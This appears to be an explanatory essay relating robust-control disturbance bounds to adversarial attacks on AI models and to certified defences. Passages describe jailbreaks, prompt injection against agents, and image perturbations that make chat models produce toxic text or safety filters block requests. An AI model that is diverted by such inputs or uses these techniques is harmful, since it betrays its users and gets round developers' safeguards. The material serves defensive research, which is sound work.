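# Bounded disturbance assumptions and whether they fit adversarial inputs to AI models

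## What robust control proves from a bounded disturbance, and four questions to ask of any bound

Robust control is the branch of engineering that designs feedback systems, such as autopilots, chemical plants and heating systems, to keep working despite outside influences. It took shape in the late 1970s and the 1980s. A disturbance is an influence on the system that its designer does not choose, such as wind on an aircraft or noise in a sensor. For each guarantee, the engineer specifies a set of disturbances and proves that the system stays safe under every disturbance in the set. The proof gives no assurance about disturbances outside it.

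Machine learning researchers have borrowed this form for AI models. A model also receives inputs that its designer does not choose, and some come from attackers who want it to fail. They might alter an image so that a classifier misreads it, word a request to get past a chatbot's training, or hide an instruction in an email that an AI assistant will read. A proof that the model behaves well on every input in some set is of little use unless the attackers' inputs lie in that set. Control engineers have had decades to learn which sets to trust, so this section starts with their version of the argument.

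### The loop, and the word "every"

A control system runs in steps. At each step it has a state x, for example the temperature of a reactor or the position and speed of an aircraft. The controller picks an action u, a disturbance w arrives from outside, and a rule f gives the next state x':

x' = f(x, u, w), with w in W.

W is the disturbance set, and its size is the bound. The controller sees the state x before it acts but does not see the disturbance w. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) states the usual goal, which is to find a control law that keeps the state in a safe set at every later step, for every starting state in that set and every disturbance in W. This goal involves no probabilities, so a sequence of disturbances that would occur naturally once in a million years counts as much as a common one.

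Proofs of this form appeal to people who work on security because they cover every sequence of disturbances in W, including the one that a malicious opponent with full knowledge of the system would pick if restricted to W. The opponent can defeat the guarantee only by using a disturbance outside W.

A one-number example shows most of what matters. Let

x' = 0.8x + w, with |w| at most 1,

and let the system be safe while |x| is at most 6. One can read x as the number of degrees by which a room misses its target temperature. The factor 0.8 already includes the thermostat's action: each step removes a fifth of the error, and then the weather adds or subtracts up to one degree. If |x| is at most 5, the next value is at most 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. A room that starts within 5 degrees of its target therefore stays within 5 degrees for ever, whatever the weather does inside its bound, and 5 is inside the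 limit of 6.

If the bound rises to 1.5, the guarantee fails. A steady push of 1.5 drives the state towards 1.5 / 0.2 = 7.5, so even a room that starts exactly on target crosses the limit of 6 at the eighth step. The state settles at five times a steady push, so with this limit the guarantee holds only for bounds up to 1.2.

The guarantee can also fail when the proof is valid but its premise is false for a single step. Suppose the bound is still 1 and the weather's pushes stay within it for a thousand steps, but then a push of 3 arrives when x is 5. The next state is 0.8 × 5 + 3 = 7.

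### Invariant sets

The interval from −5 to 5 in the example is an invariant set, which means that a system that starts inside it never leaves while disturbances stay inside W. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, define such a set S by two conditions: every possible successor of every state in S is also in S, and S lies inside the constraint set X, here the interval from −6 to 6. The first condition keeps the system in S at the next step, and so by induction at every later step. The second ensures that every state in S is safe. An engineer can therefore prove safety for all future steps by checking a single step.

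To find the largest such set, we start with all of X and remove every state from which some disturbance in W leads outside X. We then remove every state from which some disturbance leads outside the remaining set, and repeat until there are no more states to remove. With a bound of 1, no states are removed, because even from x = 6 the next state is at most 5.8. With a bound of 1.5, the upper end of the remaining interval falls to 5.63 after one round, then to 5.16, 4.57, 3.84, 2.92, 1.78 and 0.35. The eighth round removes all the remaining states, so the guarantee doesn't hold for any starting state.

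Wang and Axehill also give a condition for predicting this outcome without the pruning. It applies to systems that settle exponentially when undisturbed, and it uses the smallest closed set containing all the states the disturbances can drive the system to in the long run. An invariant set exists within closed limits exactly when this smallest set fits inside them. In the example, the smallest set extends to 5 for a disturbance bound of 1, which fits within the limit of 6, and to 7.5 for a bound of 1.5, which does not.

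A better controller can tolerate larger disturbances, up to a point. Suppose a heater in the same room can add or remove up to another half degree at each step after reading x. At x = 6 it can bring the undisturbed next value from 4.8 down to 4.3, which leaves room for a push of 1.7 instead of 1.2. Beyond 1.7, no controller with that heater can hold the room within its limits. Trodden and colleagues derive such thresholds for linear systems in general. These are sufficient conditions for failure, so no control law works above the threshold, but one may or may not exist below it. For systems that drift away when left alone, the threshold depends largely on how fast they drift, while for systems that settle by themselves, the shapes of the constraint sets matter more.

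Trodden and colleagues interpret w as false data of bounded size that an attacker injects into the control signal. They point out that above the threshold, detecting the attack does not help the operator, because no control action can keep the state in the safe region. This result matters because security engineers often rely on detection, which helps only if the defender still has an adequate response.

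### Input-to-state stability

An invariant set gives a verdict of in or out. Input-to-state stability gives a sliding scale: a bounded disturbance can push the state only a bounded distance, in proportion to a known gain function. In symbols,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |w| so far).

The term β represents the effect of the starting state and fades to zero with time. The gain function γ is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with the disturbance. For linear systems, Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* gives γ as the size of the disturbance times a constant, which is the sum of the system's responses to a unit push over all later time. In the room this constant is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5, so the state at step k is at most 0.8^k times the starting error plus five times the largest push.

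The advantage over an invariant set shows when the bound fails. After the stray push of 3, the state is 7. If the weather then stays within its bound of 1, the next states are at most 6.6, 6.28, 6.02 and 5.82, so the room is back within limits after four steps. Whether this recovery helps depends on what happens when the state passes 6. A room can be too cold for an hour without lasting harm, but returning within limits doesn't repair a burst pressure vessel or take back a password that has reached a stranger.

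Whether such a gain exists depends on the system, and a bounded input does not guarantee it. Sontag's counterexample is a continuous-time system whose state x changes at the rate −arctan(x) + w, where w is the input. With no input, the state returns to zero from any starting point. But the restoring term never exceeds π/2, about 1.57, in size, so a constant input of 2 drives the state to infinity. A more realistic example is a robot arm that rotates and extends under a standard tracking controller. It follows constant targets well, but some bounded, moving targets set off a resonance that makes its motion grow without limit. An argument that damage is bounded because the input is bounded therefore also needs a proof that the system's response to bounded inputs stays bounded.

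### What a bound costs

In *Stability of Robust Minmax Control*, Mannini and Rawlings (2026) study a controller that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, considers every sequence of disturbances that W permits, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case outcome. The plan must keep states and actions within their limits for every permitted sequence. The controller carries out the plan's first action, measures the new state, and then plans again.

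They require W to be bounded, and call this essential. In the room example, if w can be any number, then 0.8x + w can be any number too, so no limit on x is guaranteed to hold for even one step. They also warn that if W is bounded but too large, there may be no invariant set for the controller to aim at, and the set of admissible starting states may be empty. All their later theorems assume that such an invariant set exists for the W the engineer has picked. The choice of bound therefore determines whether the engineer gets a strong theorem, a weak one or none.

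The stability guarantee in *Stability of Robust Minmax Control* resembles Sontag's inequality, except that the gain function applies to the size of the assumed disturbance set W rather than to the disturbance that actually occurs. With no disturbance, a system that satisfies Sontag's inequality settles at its target, but one with the worst-case design may settle only near it, at a distance that depends on the size of W.

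Two water tanks illustrate this. The upper tank drains into the lower one by gravity, at a rate that may be up to 30 percent above or below its nominal value, and the cost function weights errors in the lower tank two hundred times as heavily as errors in the upper one. An ordinary predictive controller, which plans for the nominal rate, keeps both levels near their targets. The worst-case controller starts with both levels on target and then lowers the upper one, so that less water can surge into the lower tank. This achieves a lower worst-case cost, but it produces larger worst-case deviations from the target levels than the ordinary controller does, and it moves the upper tank off target even when the actual flow is nominal. The effect would be smaller if the weights were less lopsided. In general, though, protecting against the worst disturbances in a set worsens performance when those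 disturbances don't occur. For a chatbot, the equivalent is refusing a harmless request.

A larger W covers more of the disturbances that might occur, but it reduces performance and can make a safe design impossible, so an engineer also has reason to choose a smaller one.

### Where engineers get the set

Some of the limits that define W come from physics. The height of the water and the pipe limit how fast a tank can drain, and the outside temperature and the walls determine how fast a room loses heat. Other limits come from hardware, since a valve can open only so far and a motor has a maximum torque. These limits hold against saboteurs as well as accidents, because an attacker who takes over a motor's command signal still gets no more torque than the motor can deliver. When neither physics nor hardware gives a tight enough bound, engineers take a sensor's error range from its data sheet,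 or log disturbances for a season and add a margin.

Gao, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* that the true disturbance set is often unknown, so designers use a larger one. If that set is too large, it can leave only a small region of workable states, or none. They propose learning the set from data. If the controller knows the system's rule and measures the state exactly, it can compute the disturbance after each step. The method shrinks the initial set around the recorded disturbances, then enlarges it whenever a new one falls outside.

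What comes out is a statistical guarantee. Gao and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of a fresh disturbance falling outside the learned set is at most ε, once the number of recorded disturbances reaches

(1/ε) × 1.58 × (n + m + ln(1/δ)),

where n is the number of dimensions of the state and m the number of inequalities that describe the set. For the room, n is 1 and m is 2. To be 99.9 percent sure that at most 1 percent of disturbances escape the learned set, the designer needs about 1,570 measurements. That is cheap. But 1 percent is not zero: a system that takes a step every minute could then meet a disturbance outside its set some fourteen times a day.

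The theorem also requires the disturbances to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Weather is close enough to this for many purposes. An attacker who reads about the defence and then writes a new attack violates the condition, and no amount of earlier data can fix that. Measurement is therefore a good source for W only when the disturbance does not depend on the defence. The engineer can also check the bound while the system runs and switch to a cautious action when a disturbance exceeds it, but this check detects the breach only after the disturbance has affected the system.

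### A limit at each step, or a total budget

So far, each disturbance has had its own limit, but a bound can instead limit their combined size. *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) compares the two approaches. A step limit requires |w|² to stay below a fixed number at each step, regardless of earlier disturbances. A total budget requires only that the sum of |w|² over the whole run stay below a fixed number, so each disturbance uses up part of what is left. The companion paper on budgets, *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026), treats the remaining budget as an extra state variable that falls by |w|² after each disturbance.

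Suppose the disturbance in the room example has a total budget of 9 and the room starts on target. A single push of 3 is now allowed, but it uses the whole budget and moves the state only to 3. An opponent can bring the state almost to 5 with the same budget by starting with small pushes and making each a quarter larger than the one before, ending with a push of 1.8. No schedule that starts on target gets past 5. If the room starts at 5 instead, the budget allows a push of 3 that takes it to 7. A steady push of 1 can continue forever under the step limit but exhausts the budget after nine steps. Each limit therefore allows disturbances that the other rules out, so a proof under one does not carry over to the other.

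Mannini and Rawlings argue that the budget treats the disturbance as an opponent who allocates energy strategically, which physical disturbances do not do. The strength of a gust, for example, does not depend on how much energy earlier gusts used. They conclude that step limits seem more suitable for most practical control. The step-limited problem is also older. In the 1940s, the Soviet engineer Bulgakov asked how far a limited push at each moment could drive a system off course. Budgets came to dominate Western work in the 1980s through H-infinity control, which limits the ratio of the energy of a system's errors to the energy of its disturbances. The budget problem becomes H-infinity control when the run is infinitely long.

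Pairing step limits with nature and budgets with opponents is a modelling judgement that is easy to take too far. A step-limited proof also covers strategic opponents who stay within the limit. A budget describes a real attacker only if the attacker can run out of something, such as money, time or attempts before someone closes the account. The squared size of a push has a physical meaning for a tank or an aircraft, but someone would first have to say what it measures for a paragraph of text.

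### The vocabulary of attacks on language models

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it receives, called the prompt. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Many also add a safety filter, a separate classifier that labels prompts or outputs as harmful or harmless so that the service can block the harmful ones.

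A jailbreak is an input from the user that makes a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. The user may present the request as a scene in a novel, spread it over several innocent-looking turns, or append a string of odd characters that a computer search has found to work. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of an attacker who hides instructions in material that the AI system reads, such as a web page or an email. The hidden instructions divert the system from the user's task.

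Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. An agent fits the control loop rather well. The state x is the files, messages and accumulated text it works with, the action u is its next use of a tool, and w is whatever the web page or email contains. A safety filter that labels a single prompt is simpler because it takes one input and returns one label, with no loop.

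Security researchers begin with a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. An example is "The attacker can write one email to the user, knows which model reads it, and wants the user's contact list." A threat model plays the role that W plays in control, but it describes a person's powers and aims instead of a range of numbers. Researchers must still turn it into a set over which they can prove something, and the set can leave out much of what the threat model describes. An attacker can also design an attack with knowledge of the defence it faces, which is called an adaptive attack, whereas the weather does not change in response to a stronger roof.

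### Four questions

In machine learning, a certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. How useful a certificate is depends on the answers to four questions, and the room example already provides an answer to each, good or bad.

1. What stops a real input from leaving the set? For the motor it is the maximum torque. For the room it is the climate, and the single push of 3 shows what one exception does. For a prompt, the candidate answers are weaker. A user can type any string that the service accepts, and a limit that exists only in the mathematics of a certificate does not restrain anyone at a keyboard. Sometimes the answer lies in a different quantity: some control designs leave the size of a corruption unlimited and instead assume that only a few sensors are corrupt.

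2. Does the required behaviour stay the same across the set? In the room it does, because |x| must be at most 6 whatever the weather. In language it may not. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a Python programmer?" differ by one word and call for opposite responses. If a set contains both, a proof that the model treats all its members alike is a proof that the model gets one of them wrong.

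3. Does a certificate exist at a useful size? The room has one up to a bound of 1.2 and none at 1.5. A certificate for a set too small to contain any actual attack is correct and idle. There is also a gap between existence and discovery: a safe set may exist while the available method, for lack of computing power or because its estimates are loose, fails to find it.

4. Does the proof cover the deployed system and the property that matters? The figure of 5 depends on the factor 0.8. If the real thermostat removes only 15 percent of the error at each step, the same weather drives the room to 6.67, and the proof was about a different room. Wang and Axehill guard against this by letting the factor itself vary within a known range; here anything up to 0.83 would do. For a chatbot the mismatch can be larger. A certificate may concern the safety filter alone, while the product consists of a filter,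 a model and a set of tools. It may establish that the filter's label stays the same, when what the public cares about is whether anyone walked away with the recipe.

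## Choosing the set for images: why researchers used norm balls

Machine learning's best-known disturbance set comes from research on image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a good classifier labelled correctly and changed the pixels so slightly that people typically saw no difference, but the classifier now labelled them wrongly. To find these changes, they calculated which direction to move each pixel to raise the classifier's score for a wrong label, then moved the pixels a little that way. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, named the results adversarial examples. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a keynote lecture, Goodfellow (2018) prefers a broader definition that covers any input an attacker designs to make a model err, whether or not it started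 as a clean picture.

### Three ways to measure a change

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the standard test collection CIFAR-10, is a list of 3,072 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each of 1,024 pixels. Each value runs from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. A norm turns a list of changes into a single size. A norm ball contains every image that differs from a given starting image by at most a chosen size ε. Three norms are common:

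- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- L0 is the number of pixels that change at all, however much each one changes.

The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity radius of 8/255, so all 3,072 values in an image may each change by up to 8 levels in either direction. With 17 possible settings per value, the ball contains about 10^3,780 images, far too many to test one by one.

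Suppose an attacker moves every value by the full 8 levels, which adds a faint grain to the whole picture. The L-infinity size is 8/255, or 0.031, the L0 size is 1,024, and the L2 size is 0.031 × √3072 = 1.74. If the attacker instead turns one black pixel white, the L-infinity and L0 sizes are both 1, and the L2 size is √3 = 1.73. The two changes are almost equal in L2, but the white pixel is about 32 times larger in L-infinity, and the grain is 1,024 times larger in L0. An L-infinity bound works like the step limit in control, and an L2 bound works like the total budget.

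### The reason for a ball

Control engineers often derive the disturbance set W from what the wind or a motor can do. Researchers working on images chose the norm ball because it let them score classifiers without having people label every attacked image. Scoring requires the correct label for each attacked image, and paying people to supply these labels is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the attacked image should keep the original's label, so a computer can do the scoring alone. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) explicitly states the assumption that small changes under the chosen measure do not change the true class.

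On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the image's true label, because a larger ball contains more inputs on which to test the classifier. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the aim is to keep changes invisible.

He also explains why most researchers chose L-infinity, using MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits. Random noise of up to 0.3 of the brightness range leaves a 4 plainly a 4, but it moves the image an L2 distance of 4.8. MNIST contains a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart, so an L2 ball wide enough for the noise can include a different digit. In L-infinity the noise measures 0.3, and the closest two digits of different classes are 0.76 apart (leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s). L-infinity correctly ranks the noise as the smaller change because an L-infinity bound stops an attacker from erasing a stroke by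 concentrating the change on a few pixels.

### What real attackers are free to change

A set that makes scoring easy may poorly reflect what attackers do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the data and may change it by at most ε. They then sorted attackers by what each may submit and looked for a real example of each type.

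| What the attacker may submit | Case |
|---|---|
| A given image with a change that people cannot detect | No compelling case found |
| A given image with any change that preserves its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Anything that looks genuine to people | A banned visitor in disguise passes face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a required content | A spammer delivers an advertisement; a malware author delivers a working program |
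| Anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The pirate who streams a boxing match has viewers who want to see it and will tolerate cropping, a wide border or a film of a television screen. The spammer often composes an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. Gilmer and colleagues grant that subtle changes can help an attacker, for example by delaying discovery. But an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try a visible one or start from another image.

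They also criticised the motivating examples in the defence papers. The most common example was a stop sign with small alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. An attacker could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works against every classifier. Wind also knocks signs down, so the car's designers have to handle missing signs anyway. An attacker can also submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences made this attack easier by raising the error rate on unaltered pictures.

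Gilmer and colleagues also tested a well-regarded MNIST defence, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues had built for L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Gilmer's group altered only background pixels, away from the strokes, with no limit on the size of the changes. The digits stayed readable, and the defence failed every time. Without any knowledge of the model, they could also fool it by drawing a randomly placed line across the digit, which took a median of six tries.

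Two recent papers describe people who have a reason to keep changes small. In the attack in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), someone posts harmless-looking images online, altered so that a safety filter will label them unsafe. Other people unknowingly include the images in their requests to a chatbot, and the filter blocks those requests. If the alteration were visible, people would stop sharing the images. In *Leave My Images Alone* (2026), owners use the same technique to protect their own photos, altering them so that chat models refuse to analyse them. A single alteration aimed at three models produced refusal rates of 80 to 90 percent, and a limit of 8/255 worked best.

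These cases partly answer Gilmer and colleagues, but the limit in them is a preference rather than a strict bound. A slightly more visible change makes an image circulate slightly less, with no sudden drop at 8/255. A pixel limit is also only a rough guide to what people notice. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found that changes of 8/255 were about as noticeable, on one perceptual measure, as cropping two pixels and resizing, and that they were visible on close inspection in a minority of images. *VIP* (2025), a method for hiding visual information from such models, produced better-looking images with no fixed limit than with a limit of 0.2, because a change that disappears in a textured area stands out on a flat one.

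### Necessary but not sufficient

Goodfellow titled one of his slides "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball". He regarded the ball as a toy problem for basic research and hoped that solutions to it would also work on inputs that are harder to score. Instead, the best results came from training directly for robustness within the ball, and the defences did not carry over to attacks outside it. Madry's digit classifier failed even when attackers switched to the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Certified defences have the same weakness, because each certificate covers one particular ball.

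Carlini and colleagues, who include Goodfellow and Madry, agree that the ball is a highly limited model of real threats, but they defend its use. A real attacker can usually make small changes as well as large ones, so a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against that attacker too. Robustness in the ball is therefore necessary for robustness to real attacks, though not sufficient. Specifying a ball also makes claims about a defence testable. If a defence is claimed to be safe up to size 0.3, a successful attack of size 0.29 refutes the claim, but one of size 0.5 does not. Researchers can also rank defences tested at the same ε. This mattered because, by 2018, three papers had together shown that 18 defences were weaker than their inventors reported.

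The argument for necessity is sound when the attacker controls every pixel, as someone uploading a file does. It is weaker when the attacker puts stickers on a street sign, because they cannot set individual pixels in the car's camera. Even if robustness in the ball is necessary, it may not be worth the accuracy lost on clean pictures. Goodfellow's lecture includes a comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which the best defended model made more mistakes on clean pictures than an undefended one. It made fewer mistakes overall only if attacks made up at least 7.1 percent of the inputs.

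### When the label changes inside the ball

The case for necessity also depends on the assumption that every image in the ball should have the same label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this assumption can fail for images, as it does for the two Python questions that differ by one word.

For each image, they define ε* as the size of the smallest change that makes people give it a different label. A model whose answer stays constant beyond ε* keeps its old label for some images that people would label differently, but if its answer stays constant only up to ε*, larger changes that don't matter to people may still alter it. In one of their examples, an L2 change of 19 is enough to replace a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.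 Any L2 ball that includes all such noise also includes the pineapple image.

A better distance would solve this if it always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as perfect classification, since anyone who had it could give a new image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

Their experiment used MNIST. For each of 100 digits, a program looked for the nearest digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within an L-infinity limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70 percent of labellers agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.4, 37 percent of the program's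 images and 88 percent of the handmade ones succeeded. With a limit of 0.3, the figures were 21 and 26 percent.

The researchers gave the images made at the 0.4 limit to a model certified for the same limit. For 87 percent of ordinary test digits, the certificate proved that the model would return the correct original label under any change within that limit. On the program's 100 images, the model kept the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. The proof correctly established that the model's answer would not change, but for many of these images it should have changed.

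Goodfellow's distances already pointed to the problem. If the closest 4 and 9 are 0.76 apart, the image halfway between them is 0.38 from each, so certifying both digits at a radius of 0.4 would require the model to label that image both 4 and 9.

Robust training reduced agreement with people on images that had been altered enough to change the label people gave them. With alterations limited to 0.3, an undefended model agreed with people on 33 percent of these images, and a model trained against changes of that size agreed on none.

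A limit of 0.4 is about thirteen times 8/255, so these results could be peculiar to large balls around simple digits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8/255. Their best classifier labelled 74 percent of attacked images correctly, three points more than the previous record. They showed people the attacked images that had fooled it, and estimated that about 10 percent of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. This figure is rough because the human study was small, but it matches their separate forecast that robustness will level off near 90 percent regardless of training compute. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The 8/255 ball is therefore slightly too large for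 every image in it to keep its label, and classifiers are still far from robust within it.

### Pictures sent to chat models

Many chat models now accept pictures as well as text. A network called an image encoder first turns the pixels into numbers the language model can process. The natural way to measure distance between images is the same here as for a classifier, and researchers have kept the norm ball and its usual limits.

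Undefended models do badly inside the ball. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA, an open chat model, with changes of up to 8/255. With its standard encoder, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 55 percent to 12 percent under one attack and to zero under a stronger series of attacks. They then replaced the encoder with one trained on attacked images and trained the rest of the model in a similar way. This version kept 30 percent accuracy under the stronger attacks, but its accuracy on clean pictures was five points lower.

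An attacker who uploads a picture has no reason to stop at 8/255. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) tested encoders trained against changes of up to 4/255 on two kinds of jailbreak that exceed that limit. In the first, the attacker alters a harmless picture, with a pixel limit many times larger than 8/255, to make the model produce toxic text. Over 1,200 prompts, the standard encoder led to 503 toxic outputs and the best robust encoder to 137. In the second, which has no pixel limit, the attacker writes harmful words into the picture and attaches a generated image of something harmful. This attack succeeded 62 percent of the time with the standard encoder and 45 to 48 percent with the robust ones. Training on small changes therefore removed nearly three quarters of the toxic outputs in the first test but only about a quarter of the successes in the second. The comparison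 is loose because the attacks differ in more than their limits, but resistance to faint pixel changes need not bring resistance to words written across a picture.

Raising the limit helps attackers more against some models than others. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports attacks meant to make four models describe a picture as something quite different. Success generally rose with the limit and passed 45 percent for one model, but stayed around 2 percent for another at every limit. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) raises the limit to 255/255, which lets every pixel take any value, and finds that jailbreaks succeed slightly less often than at smaller limits. An unlimited attacker can make every change that a limited one can, so the search for an effective image must have gone worse. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern hardness inversion and treat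 it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation.

The service that runs the chat model cannot enforce a pixel limit either, because the ball is centred on an original picture that the service never receives. It receives one file, which may be a photograph with changes of 8 levels, the same photograph with changes of 80, or a picture drawn from scratch. By contrast, an engineer who knows a room's rule and measures its temperature can at least work out afterwards that a push exceeded the bound.

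## Computing a certificate for an image classifier, and what it leaves out

A service can compute a certified radius for the picture it receives without having the original. This is the largest distance from the received picture within which a proof shows that the classifier's label stays the same. If the original lies within that radius, the classifier would have given it the same label. The proof does not establish that the label is correct, and an attacker who changes a picture by more than the radius may produce one that the classifier mislabels and that still has a large certified radius.

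Researchers want proofs because a failed attack is weak evidence that a classifier is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten 8 in which an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1 of the brightness range. A standard attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts found no change that fooled the classifier, but an exhaustive search found one that caused it to classify the image as a 2. Such searches are too slow for large networks, so most certificates come from one of three faster methods.

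### Interval bound propagation

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and usually applies a rule such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives a score for each label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. Interval bound propagation runs the same calculation with ranges instead of single values, starting with a range for each pixel and working through the layers to a range for each score.

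Suppose a network has one input x and two neurons that each compute max(0, x). The score is twice the first neuron minus the second, and a positive score means "cat". The input is 1 and an attacker may change it by up to 0.1, so x lies in [0.9, 1.1], and so does each neuron's value. The score is at least 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7 and at most 2 × 1.1 − 0.9 = 1.3. Both bounds are positive, which proves that the label is "cat" for every permitted x.

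Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its midpoint μ and half-width r. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns these into

μ' = Wμ + b and r' = |W| r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. In the example the new midpoint is 2 − 1 = 1 and the new half-width is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so one can apply it directly to both ends of a range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

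The half-widths add up even when the weights have opposite signs, which makes the bounds loose. Suppose the score is the first neuron minus the second, plus 0.1. Both neurons have the same value x, so the score is always 0.1. But the interval calculation treats the neurons as if they could vary independently. It combines 0.9 from one with 1.1 from the other, which gives [−0.2, 0.2] for the difference and [−0.1, 0.3] for the score. Because that range includes negative numbers, the method can't certify the label, even though the label never changes.

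Cutting the range of x into four pieces would fix this example, because the difference would then be at most 0.05 in size within each piece. But even a small image, such as one from CIFAR-10, has 3,072 values, and cutting each range into four would produce 4^3072 boxes. Modern verifiers use more efficient cuts and track some of the dependence between neurons, but exact methods still take exponential time in the worst case.

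Changing the network has worked better than refining the calculation. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to have tight interval bounds, starting with a radius of zero and raising it slowly. On CIFAR-10 with the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255, the networks reached a certified accuracy of 32 percent, compared with 22 percent for the best earlier method. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that the label stays the same within the stated radius.

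A more recent experiment shows how much certification depends on this training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first trained a seven-layer network on attacked images with a limit of 2/255. It correctly classified 72 percent of test images under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. They then trained a second network of the same design to imitate the first while keeping its interval bounds tight, and the verifier certified it on 65 percent of test images.

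### Lipschitz bounds

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input a distance s moves its list of scores by at most L × s. L is the same kind of gain used in input-to-state stability, but for a single pass through the network instead of a loop.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove that the label stays the same for every L2 change smaller than

margin / (√2 × L),

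where the margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The √2 comes from the worst case, in which a change lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by equal amounts. If the scores move a distance m in total, each of these two moves by m/√2, and the gap closes by √2 × m. With scores of 5 and 2 and L = 3, the certified radius is 3 / (1.41 × 3) = 0.71.

Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on L. The defender computes this bound once, and each certificate then needs only an ordinary run of the network. The bound can be far too large because the change that one layer stretches most may not be the change that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite. Together they leave all distances unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4.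 For a network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a bound about 40 times the steepest slope they could find.

Designers can remove most of this slack by building networks from layers that only rotate or reflect their input. Such layers preserve every distance, so each has a constant of exactly 1, and the product of these constants is also 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) combines these layers with simple steps that never increase a distance, such as taking absolute values. Earlier networks of this type soon stopped improving as they grew, but LipNeXt kept improving up to two billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

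### Randomized smoothing

Both methods so far require access to the network's weights. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, but it certifies a new classifier built around the old one. In the version of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image and returns the label that the original classifier is most likely to give to the noisy result. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. The label then stays the same for every L2 change smaller than

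R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a Gaussian variable falls with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65 = 1.16.

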